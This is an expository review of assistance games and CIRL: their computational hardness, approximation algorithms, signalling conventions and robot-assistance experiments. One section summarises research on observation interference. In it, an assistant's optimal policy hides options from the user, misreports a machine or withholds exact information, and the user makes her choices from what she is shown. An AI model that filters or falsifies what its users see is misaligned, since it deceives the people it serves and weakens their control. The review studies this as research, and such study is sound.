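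This easy case resembles a CIRL game, since the human knows everything that the robot knows. The easy case would apply if the robot could not see what she does. The robot would then have to choose one action for all goals, and a planner could try each action with the human's best response. In the six-goal example, the planner would compare three actions and choose A, which succeeds with four goals. The problem becomes hard again once the robot can see the human's action, because she can use it to pass on information and the planner has to decide what each signal should mean.

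Chu and Halpern (2001), in *On the NP-Completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy in Games*, studied games in which chance moves first, each player then moves once, and all players receive the same payoff. They proved that deciding whether the players can reach a given average payoff is NP-complete. For the proof, they built a game from a logical formula made of clauses such as "x or not y or z", where the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true.

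In their game, chance picks a clause and one of its three terms. The first player sees only the variable in that term and declares it true or false. The second player sees only the clause and names one of its terms. The players receive 3 if the second player names the term that chance picked and the first player's answer makes that term true, and otherwise nothing. The second player names the right term one time in three, so the average payoff can't exceed 1. It reaches 1 only if the first player's answers make at least one term true in every clause.

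Chu and Halpern also point out that the difficulty depends on how the input describes the game. If the input lists the average payoff of every combination of strategies, a computer only has to find the largest payoff. For the six-goal game, this list would have 576 entries, but in general it is exponentially longer than a description of the game itself.

They add that essentially the same argument rules out fast methods that come within a fixed fraction of the optimum, but they don't give the fraction. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove hardness for a team in which only one player has private information. They also identify the exact fraction and give an algorithm that reaches it.

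### A policy built from pairs

Their algorithm treats a robot policy as a set S of pairs, each consisting of a human action and the robot's response to it. The set may contain only one pair for each human action. If the human responds as well as possible, the reward for a goal θ is

V_θ(S) = max over (aᴴ, aᴿ) in S of r(aᴴ, aᴿ; θ).

This function is submodular, which means that adding a pair to S never gains more after other pairs have been added. In the six-goal example, adding "right hand: B" to an empty policy gains three goals, but adding it to a policy that already contains "left hand: A" gains only goal 5. The permitted sets form a partition matroid, a structure in which items are divided into groups and a set may take only a limited number from each. Here the pairs are grouped by human action, and a set may contain at most one pair from each group.

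Good approximation methods exist for submodular functions on matroids, but the simple greedy method is no longer enough. Suppose the human wants tea or coffee with equal probability and can press a red or a blue button. The robot can bring either drink after red, but only tea after blue. A greedy planner might start by assigning tea to red. The human can then never get coffee, so the team earns 1/2 on average. The optimal policy uses red for coffee and blue for tea, and earns 1.

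Ananthakrishnan and colleagues instead let the planner mix responses temporarily. Each pair receives a weight from 0 to 1, and the weights for each human action add up to at most 1. If rewards are 0 or 1, the relaxed value of a goal is

min(1, total weight of the pairs that satisfy it).

This function is concave, so a computer can maximise it efficiently. The planner then rounds the weights by randomly drawing one response for each signal.

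In the six-goal example, suppose B and C each have weight 1/2 for both signals. Every goal has a total weight of 1, so the relaxed value is 1. If the planner draws the two responses independently, half of the time it picks the same action twice and satisfies three goals. Otherwise it satisfies all six, so the average reward is 0.75. With k signals and k actions that satisfy separate sets of goals, equal weights give an average reward of 1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ, which falls towards 1 − 1/e as k grows.

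The preprint's pseudocode for rounding does not always meet this bound, because it replaces whole policies at once. It could choose between "B for both signals" and "C for both signals", which average only 1/2 in the example. Drawing independently for each signal avoids the problem, so the error does not affect the theorem.

### Two players who learn separately

The main theorems concern a game repeated for T rounds, with a new θ in every round. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure a team's performance by its regret,

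(1 − 1/e) × (total reward of the best fixed policy pair) − (total reward earned).

If regret grows more slowly than T, the team's average reward eventually reaches at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair would have earned. After each round, the robot also sees the reward, which the robot in the 2016 game cannot use.

A single planner who controls both players can keep regret over T rounds on the order of √T, in time polynomial in the number of goals, actions and rounds. When the players learn separately, the human runs this planner's algorithm on the goals she has had so far and follows her half of the resulting policy pair. The robot can't compute its half because it has never seen the goals. Instead, it runs a separate learning program for each human action to find, by trial and error, which response earns the most.

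Every time the human changes her policy, the robot has to learn again what her actions mean, so the human's algorithm must be stable and the robot's must adapt quickly. In the preprint's version, the human changes policies only about √T times. A standard learning program that has to follow p changes over T rounds loses on the order of √(Tp). With p = √T, this is T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors and the dependence on the number of actions.

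The players can do better if they agree on a code before the game. The human then announces each change to the robot's policy with a secret string of actions, followed by a description of the new policy. With two signals, three robot actions and a million rounds, the string is 40 signals long, and four more are enough to identify one of the nine robot policies. She can't use those 44 rounds to pursue her goals, but the robot no longer has to learn by trial and error. Because the players draw the string at random, the chance that it appears by accident during normal play is at most one in a million.

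This reduces regret to the order of √T. Ignoring logarithmic factors, cutting the average regret per round to a tenth then takes 100 times as many rounds, rather than 10,000 times as many at the slower rate. No method can improve on √T in general, even if the human has only one action. No polynomial-time method can achieve slowly growing regret against a fraction higher than 1 − 1/e, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm that never answers "yes" wrongly and has a limited chance of missing a true "yes".

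The goals may change from round to round, but the sequence must be fixed before play begins, because an adversary that chose each goal after watching the players could keep them from learning. With three goals and two signals, some fixed pair would have succeeded in at least two thirds of the rounds, while the adversary can limit the players to half. Their regret against the full reward of the best pair then grows by at least 1/6 per round.

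The more important restriction is that θ is new in every round. In the kitchen, the human wants the same meal throughout, so she can reveal it over several actions. What she adds now also limits what the team can cook later. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave long interactions with one fixed θ to future work. They do not know whether √T is possible without an agreed code. The guarantee also requires the human to run her half of the algorithm.

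### Four levels of reasoning

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac keep θ fixed and ask when a single action by the human is enough to identify what she wants. The human moves first at each step, as in the one-round game. Their method, Pragmatic–Pedagogic Best Response, starts from a human who ignores the robot and adds three levels of reasoning.

| Level | Player | How the player chooses |
|---|---|---|
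| H0 | Human working alone | Prefers actions that bring her closer to her goal without help |
| R1 | Robot using standard IRL | Assumes the human is H0, updates its belief and responds |
| H2 | Human who teaches | Works out how R1 would respond and picks the action with the best result |
| R3 | Robot that expects teaching | Assumes the human is H2, updates its belief and responds |

The real robot acts as R3 and only simulates the other levels. Like QMDP, it evaluates responses with full-information values, meaning the reward the team would collect from then on if both players knew θ. But R3 interprets the human's action as a deliberate signal, and in the games that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identify, her action does reveal θ.

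Their example uses two Tetris-like shapes of four blocks, here called wide and tall. Two blocks are already stacked, and the human and the robot will each add one, at the side or on top. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 and each incorrect block earns −1.

If the human worked alone and wanted the wide shape, she would have to place her next block at the side. For the tall shape, she could start with either position. Suppose the robot's prior belief in the wide shape is b. When R1 sees a block at the side, it assigns this action a probability of 1 for the wide shape and 1/2 for the tall one, so its new belief in the wide shape is

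b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

The belief can't rise higher than this, because R1 assumes that she never makes a mistake. If b is 0.2, the belief rises only to 1/3, so R1 puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If she puts her block on top instead, R1 is certain that she wants the tall shape and completes it with a block at the side. She therefore can't get the wide shape whenever b is below 1/3.

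H2 takes R1's responses into account. At this level, R1 chooses with some noise, controlled by a parameter βᴿ that works like the β of a Boltzmann-rational human. The table shows the results for b = 0.2 and βᴿ = 1.

| Human's block | Chance that R1 builds at the side | Average reward if she wants wide | Average reward if she wants tall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | 0.34 | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| Top | 0.88 | −0.24 | 1.76 |

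H2 therefore builds at the side if she wants the wide shape and on top if she wants the tall one. R3's belief update uses this policy, so a block at the side raises its belief in the wide shape to 1. R3 then adds another block at the side, and the team earns the full reward of 2. The two actions were equally good ways for H0 to start the tall shape, but H2's choice between them now shows R3 which shape she wants.

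Without noise, R1 would build the tall shape after either action, so H2 would have no reason to prefer one. With noise, R1 sometimes responds unexpectedly, which makes the average reward slightly different for the two actions, so H2 prefers the one with the higher average.

### When one action is enough

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call a game action-separable, at a given state and belief, if it meets two conditions as both players become perfectly rational. First, H2's best actions for any one goal must differ from her best actions for every other goal. Second, each of these actions, followed by the best response, must earn the goal's full-information value, so that signalling loses no value.

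They prove that H2 and R3 then form an optimal policy pair for the whole remaining game. The human's action reveals θ, and both players can act with full information from then on. Signalling θ loses no reward, so the team earns as much as if the robot had known θ from the start, which is the most any pair can earn. There is no need to search for a fixed point, as Fisac and colleagues did, or to continue with further levels.

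Their algorithm also checks both conditions and reports if the game fails either of them. Once it has the full-information values, its running time is proportional to

|Θ| · |Aᴴ| · |Aᴿ|.

This is only 8 for the block example. Computing the full-information values still requires solving an MDP over the two players' joint actions for every goal, so a very large Θ or a large world remains a problem.

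The two-step kitchen with two recipes also qualifies if the human moves first and both meals are equally likely. She can't finish either meal alone in two steps, so H0 acts at random and R1 learns nothing from her actions. But R1's responses still suit some of her actions better than others. The table gives the chance that the right meal is still possible after R1's response, with βᴿ = 1.

| Human's first action | Sandwich | Soup |
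|---|---|---|
| Bread | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Meat | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Tomatoes | 0 | 0.83 |
| Wait | 0.62 | 0 |

H2 adds bread for a sandwich and tomatoes for soup, and R3 can complete either meal with her. This takes 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 combinations of recipe and actions. It also picks out one convention, while exact planning may find several equally good ones.

### Limits of the easy class

In an action-separable game, every goal needs at least one action of its own, so there must be at least as many human actions as goals. A kitchen with four actions and five recipes is therefore not action-separable. The 27 goals from three features would require at least 27 different actions. The building game has over 20,000 actions, far too few for its roughly 10⁴⁰⁰ goals. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also treat actions as identical if they differ only in where the structure stands or which way it faces, so the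 human can't use these differences as extra signals.

Even with enough actions, the human may lose reward by signalling. The office-supplies example violates the second condition because a human with θ = 0.49 has to give up 0.02 in reward on her own turn to signal.

Some games outside the class are still easy for the right policy pair. In the six-goal covering game, two signals can't identify six goals, but responding to them with B and C always succeeds. The robot doesn't need to distinguish goals 1, 2 and 5, because B satisfies all three. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave to future work the games in which one action is best for several goals and only partly reveals the human's goal.

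Even within the class, the theorem describes a limit in which the human is perfectly rational. With b = 0.2, βᴿ = 1 and a human β of 5, their formulas give R3 a belief of about 0.71 in the wide shape after a block at the side. This is enough to build the right shape and well above R1's ceiling of 1/3. But if b is 0.01, the belief is only about 0.02. A human who wants the tall shape then gains just 0.017 by building on top, so she builds at the side almost half of the time, and the robot learns little from a block there. The human's β would have to be about 270 before a block at the side raised the belief above 1/2.

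Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested the method with these two shapes in simulation, not with people, over a range of priors and noise levels. The simulated decision came after the first two blocks because the first block looks the same for both shapes. It was also the last decision in the game, so the test did not cover any of the longer games that the theorem applies to.

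## Why a working robot is harder than these games

In most of the games so far, the players act in discrete steps, see the same things and choose from a list of actions. A robot helping someone at a real kitchen counter can't rely on any of these conditions, and each difference breaks a different part of the solvers. The person may also behave unlike any of the humans in the models.

### Time to answer

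Lazarski and Fernández Fisac still describe planning over beliefs as intractable at run time outside the special class of games that their method solves. A robot can avoid planning at run time if a solver finds the best conditional plan for a kitchen in advance, because the robot then only has to look up its next action. But the plan holds for only one set of ingredients, one set of recipes and one prior, so the solver has to start again if the user brings home something new. AssistanceZero also does most of its computation in advance, but its network can handle new houses from the collection it trained on.

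The alternative is to search during the task and examine only a few of the possible futures. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot that cooks with a person who wants one of 30 meals. The two take turns, and a meal takes 18.7 steps on average. The robot builds a tree in which its actions alternate with the person's. With B actions at each turn and a depth of D turns, the tree has Bᴰ endpoints. If 40 actions were possible at every turn, the robot would have to score 2.56 million endpoints to look four turns ahead, and about 10³⁰ to look to the end of an average meal.

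Ghose and colleagues found it intractable to expand the full tree beyond a single step. They kept only the five most likely actions at each turn, judged by how often each action had followed the same preceding actions in sample sequences, and looked four turns ahead. That leaves 5⁴ = 625 endpoints and covers about a fifth of a meal. Computing an exact belief would also have taken too much computation, because the steps of a recipe can come in so many orders, so they trained a neural network to estimate the belief from 10,000 valid sequences for each meal. On sequences held back from training, the network picked the right meal 83.86% of the time.

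In this task the person waits while the robot plans, but a robot arm steered with a joystick has to respond to each movement of the joystick within a fraction of a second.

### Continuous motion and sensing

Exact value iteration and the adapted point-based method work through lists of states and actions, so they cannot represent an arm whose position varies continuously or a joystick that the user can push by any amount. Tree search works better with continuous positions but works poorly with continuous actions, because two simulations would almost never contain exactly the same push of the joystick. The program would visit each branch only once, which is too few times to judge it. AssistanceZero and the method of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also choose from finite lists of actions.

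The usual remedy is to divide each continuous quantity into a few levels. For an arm with seven joints and ten positions per joint, this gives 10 million states. Halving the spacing between positions multiplies the number of states by 2⁷ = 128, to about 1.3 billion. Neither count includes anything else in the room.

The number of actions is a bigger problem. A joystick with three axes and three levels per axis gives 27 actions. If the robot also has 27, there are 27²⁸ two-step conditional plans, or about 10⁴⁰. With five levels per axis, each player has 125 actions and the number of plans rises to about 10²⁶⁴. Smaller steps also lengthen the game. A hand that moves one centimetre per step needs 50 steps to reach a cup half a metre away, and 100 if it moves half a centimetre per step. Ten-centimetre steps would shorten the horizon to five, but the hand might then be unable to grasp the cup.

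Ghose and colleagues' robot plans in symbols instead, with actions such as "gather" and "pour" and facts such as whether the stove is on. On the real robot, other programs translate between these symbols and the physical kitchen. An overhead camera locates the ingredients, which are artificial and sit in containers of different colours. Beads stand in for liquids. Ghose and colleagues asked the person to say aloud what she was doing so that the system would not have to recognise her actions on video. The planners they compared all used the symbolic description, so the comparison cannot measure how much reward is lost by simplifying the kitchen this way. Malik and colleagues had conceded in 2018 that their work was still far from handling a continuous world with many dimensions.

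### When the robot sees what the human does not

The human in a CIRL game knows everything the robot knows. But a real robot might have a sensor in its gripper that can tell whether the milk is sour, while the human across the kitchen cannot. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) studied CIRL games extended in this way in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. Each player makes its own observations, and its policy depends on everything it has privately seen and done.

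The 2016 reduction kept the coordinator's hidden state small because θ was the only private information. If the robot also makes private observations, the hidden state must include its history of them, as in a general Dec-POMDP. A robot that receives one of two private readings at each step has 1,024 possible histories after ten steps. In a CIRL game, the coordinator could tell a robot with four actions which one to take. Here it must choose a rule that assigns an action to each possible history, and there are about 10⁶¹⁶ such rules. If the human also makes private observations, her decision rule grows in the same way.

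The 2018 update also fails, because it picks the human's best action separately for each world state. If sour milk and fresh milk are different states, the update would have her pour the fresh milk and leave the sour milk alone, even though she can't tell them apart. It therefore computes a value that no real policy could achieve.

Emmons and colleagues note that these games are computationally equivalent to two-player Dec-POMDPs, so finding an optimal pair of policies is NEXP-hard in general. This is true even when the robot knows the human's goal. If Θ has only one value, the game is still an ordinary two-player Dec-POMDP, which is at least as hard to solve as the tiling puzzle.

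The human and the robot now have to signal to each other. In one of Emmons and colleagues' examples, a user wants to install one of ten versions of a software package, and only the assistant knows which versions are compatible with her other software. It can't send her a message, but it can hide any of the versions from the list she sees, which gives it 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible actions. In the optimal solution, it hides the incompatible versions, and she picks from the rest as though the list were complete.

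If the players could tell each other everything they observed at each step, neither would have a private history. Emmons and colleagues prove that when the assistant has an unlimited channel to the human, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant hides nothing from her. But they add that communicating takes a person time and effort, and that in practice the human and the assistant may not understand each other.

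### Many conventions, equally good

Even with unlimited computing power, the robot would still have to choose among equally good ways to interpret the human's signals. Suppose there are n equally likely goals and n signals that don't affect the reward. Any one-to-one code between goals and signals is optimal, and there are n! such codes, which is 6 for three goals and 120 for five. If the human and the robot each pick a code independently at random, the robot identifies the right goal one time in n, the same as if it had guessed.

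Some codes may be less natural than others. Emmons and colleagues describe a user who chooses between two computers for a job. She cares a lot about whether a computer uses graphics processors or ordinary processors, and only a little about its brand. The assistant will later choose between the two kinds of computer on her behalf, but both computers on offer today use ordinary processors. In one optimal pair, she takes the first computer if she generally prefers graphics processors and the second if she doesn't, whatever their brands. Hardly anybody would do this without a prior agreement, and a person who takes the brand she likes reveals nothing about her stronger preference.

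If she acts that way, the assistant's best response is to misreport one of the machines, so that she thinks she is choosing between the two kinds. Emmons and colleagues prove that in some games, every optimal pair of strategies has either the human giving up this simple way of choosing or the assistant interfering with what she sees. Neither is necessary if the players can communicate freely.

The focal point that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac rely on is more likely than an arbitrary code to match a stranger's habits, but they haven't yet tested whether it does.

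### The 2018 pilot

Malik and colleagues tested their solutions in a small pilot with ten men and two women aged 18 to 25. Ten of the twelve had a technical background. They played a cooking game on a computer with two virtual robots, one that expected to be taught and one that used standard IRL, and were told which was which. Each game had three ingredients, two time steps and between two and five recipes. The robot moved first, and the participant saw its move before choosing their own. Each person played once with each robot at each number of recipes, for a total of eight games.

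Over all the games, the robot that expected teaching did only marginally better (p = 0.08), but its advantage depended on the number of recipes (p = 0.002). The robots did about equally well with two, three or four recipes. With five, the robot that expected teaching was clearly better, though this result comes from twelve games with each robot. Ten of the twelve participants preferred the robot that expected teaching, and nine found it easier to work with.

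Many participants said they had behaved much the same way with both robots. One was "picking her ingredients to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible" whichever robot she had. If that is typical, people may teach without being asked, at least in a game this short. Malik and colleagues wrote that the computational challenges of CIRL had kept the task relatively simple, and that the short horizon may have made teaching easier. They left open whether people would teach as well over a longer task. In the main text they call the pilot very preliminary, which is a better description than the "strong evidence" they claim in the appendix.

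### When the robot expects the wrong person

A simulation in the same paper, set in a kitchen with three ingredients and four recipes, varied the human's actual behaviour separately from the behaviour the robot expected. Some simulated humans followed the computed teaching policy, and others acted as if they were alone. In each group, some made Boltzmann-style mistakes. The table gives the share of games in which the team made the right meal.

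| Human's actual behaviour | Robot expects teaching, no mistakes | Robot expects teaching and mistakes | Robot expects no teaching, no mistakes | Robot expects no teaching, but mistakes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches, no mistakes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 94% |
| Teaches, with mistakes | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% | 91% |
| Does not teach, no mistakes | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% | 70% |
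| Does not teach, with mistakes | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% | 41% |

The human's behavior affected success far more than the robot's expectations did. Success averaged above 90% when she taught, about 70% when she didn't, and about 40% when she also made mistakes. Averaged over all the humans, three of the four robots succeeded 76 or 77% of the time. A robot that expected no teaching still succeeded every time with a perfect teacher if it also expected no mistakes. A larger test gave a similar pattern with ten versions of each kind of human, half of them biased towards waiting.

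Teaching does better in these figures, but the simulated teacher follows a policy that the solver computed. A person would have to work out an equally informative way to teach on her own.

The table is also relevant to a dispute about robots that expect to be taught. According to Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, some researchers doubt that these robots are useful, because they may be more sensitive to a wrong assumption about the human. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that such a robot responds more strongly to what the person does, which gives her more control over the result even if the robot's model of her is inaccurate. In the 2018 simulation, expecting to be taught did the robot no visible harm when the human didn't teach and made no mistakes. When the human did make mistakes, the robot with the correct model did best, at 48% against 36 to 41% for the others.

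A model of human error can change how much a robot should tell someone. In another example from Emmons and colleagues, a user must choose between two settings. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show her a full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary that says only which setting is better. A perfectly rational user does equally well with either. With the summary, a Boltzmann-rational user with β = 1 always chooses between expected values of 4 and 0, and she earns 3.93 on average. With the manual she earns 3.86, because she often chooses the wrong setting when the right one is worth only 1. The assistant should therefore withhold the exact values, but only if she actually makes mistakes this way.

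### Robots that infer a goal during the task

Recent robot experiments assume the human's policy or learn it from data, then look for a good response to it. They differ in how they obtain a list of goals and in how far ahead they plan.

Ghose and colleagues' 2026 planner is closest in spirit to CIRL, because the robot tries to create situations where the person's next action will reveal what she wants. The robot takes steps that suit many recipes, such as fetching a spoon, so that the steps left for her are more specific to one meal. In simulation, it averaged 0.70 steps more than the minimum, compared with 7.02 for a planner that mainly sought information and 11.0 for one that updated its belief without steering her towards revealing choices. But the simulated human followed the same kind of recipe sequences used to train the robot's goal predictor. The real robot was tested in two case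 studies, with one of the researchers as the cook. It took one extra step in the first and three in the second, while the other methods took between seven and ten.

A CIRL game also assumes that θ never changes. In *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025), a person may start a salad and then reach for the chocolate. The robot must work out which of her earlier actions still matter, and after n actions there are 2ⁿ possible subsets, or about a million after 20. The planner discards the least general actions first, since a step that many recipes share is more likely to remain useful. It keeps only a limited number of candidate histories and builds a planning tree for each. The planner uses 30 recipes and a bank of possible human policies, and it treats a change of goal as likely once none of the candidate histories fits any of those policies.

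*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) drops the fixed list of goals. The user steers a robot arm with a joystick while a language model repeatedly proposes goals that suit the scene, such as opening the oven. The program groups equivalent proposals and stops when it estimates at least a 95% chance that the next one would repeat an earlier one. If exactly one goal has come up only once in twenty proposals, the estimate is 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. This estimate covers only the goals the language model tends to propose, so the user's own goal may still be missing.

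The robot then compares the user's joystick movement with the movement that would serve each goal, and it weights each goal by

exp(β(cos φ + 1)),

where φ is the angle between the two movements. Suppose β is 1, two goals start out equally likely, and the user pushes straight towards the first and at right angles to the second. Each update multiplies the odds by e, so the belief in the first goal rises to 0.73 and then to 0.88. Above 0.8, the robot starts to help by mixing its own movement into hers with a weight of 10%. If her movements fit none of the goals, it leaves her in full control.

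The system is fast enough for continuous control because it doesn't plan over beliefs. The slow language model runs alongside the controller, and the robot assists with the most likely goal. It never acts to gather information or accounts for how its help will change what the user does.

Twelve people tried the system, and eleven preferred it to the alternatives, which included steering the robot without help. They finished about as many tasks as they did unaided, in about the same time, but spent less of that time steering. In an unfamiliar scene, they had to steer through the whole task the first time because the robot had no stored skill for it. By the third attempt, they succeeded every time. One user said that a rival system, which also inferred goals with a language model, "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal".

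| Study | Goals considered | How the robot plans | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghose and colleagues, 2025 | 30 recipes, may change during the task | A tree for each plausible history | Number of possible histories; needs a bank of human policies |
| Ghose and colleagues, 2026 | 30 recipes, fixed | Four turns ahead, five actions per turn | Size of the tree; needs a bank of human policies |
| Fu and colleagues, 2026 | Whatever a language model proposes | Helps with the likeliest goal, no planning over beliefs | Whether the list contains the user's goal; quality of the robot's skills |

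### Computation or the human model?

Malik and colleagues treated computation as the obstacle to remove first. They planned to develop a better solver so that they could study larger problems with real people. A good argument for this order is that researchers must be able to compute what a robot that expects optimal teaching would do before they can test whether people teach it well over a twenty-step task.

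The case for putting human models and priors first is that they can limit a robot's performance even when computation is not the problem. Malik and colleagues could solve their four-recipe kitchen exactly, yet success ranged from 100% down to 36% depending on the human the robot worked with. In the building game, the assistants that trained with reward-maximising humans did worst across the range of human models. Fu and colleagues regard the choice of goals as critical, since a robot can't infer a goal that is missing from its list. A robot also can't work out by planning alone which of several optimal conventions a stranger will follow.

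The two views partly concern different aims. Computation still prevents anyone from finding an optimal pair of policies for a realistic task. For a robot that only needs to be useful, the stronger evidence suggests that the obstacles are the human model and the list of goals, because the 2026 joystick system helped people without planning over beliefs. That evidence is thin, however. A proper test would give the same people two robots with the same human model, one planning exactly and the other approximately, and none of these studies did this.

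Reducing one obstacle can also make another worse. Modeling a person more realistically, as someone who remembers, learns and changes her mind, gives the planner more to keep track of. A planner that saves time by considering only the person's five most likely actions relies on its model to identify them, and the robot has no plan if she does something else.
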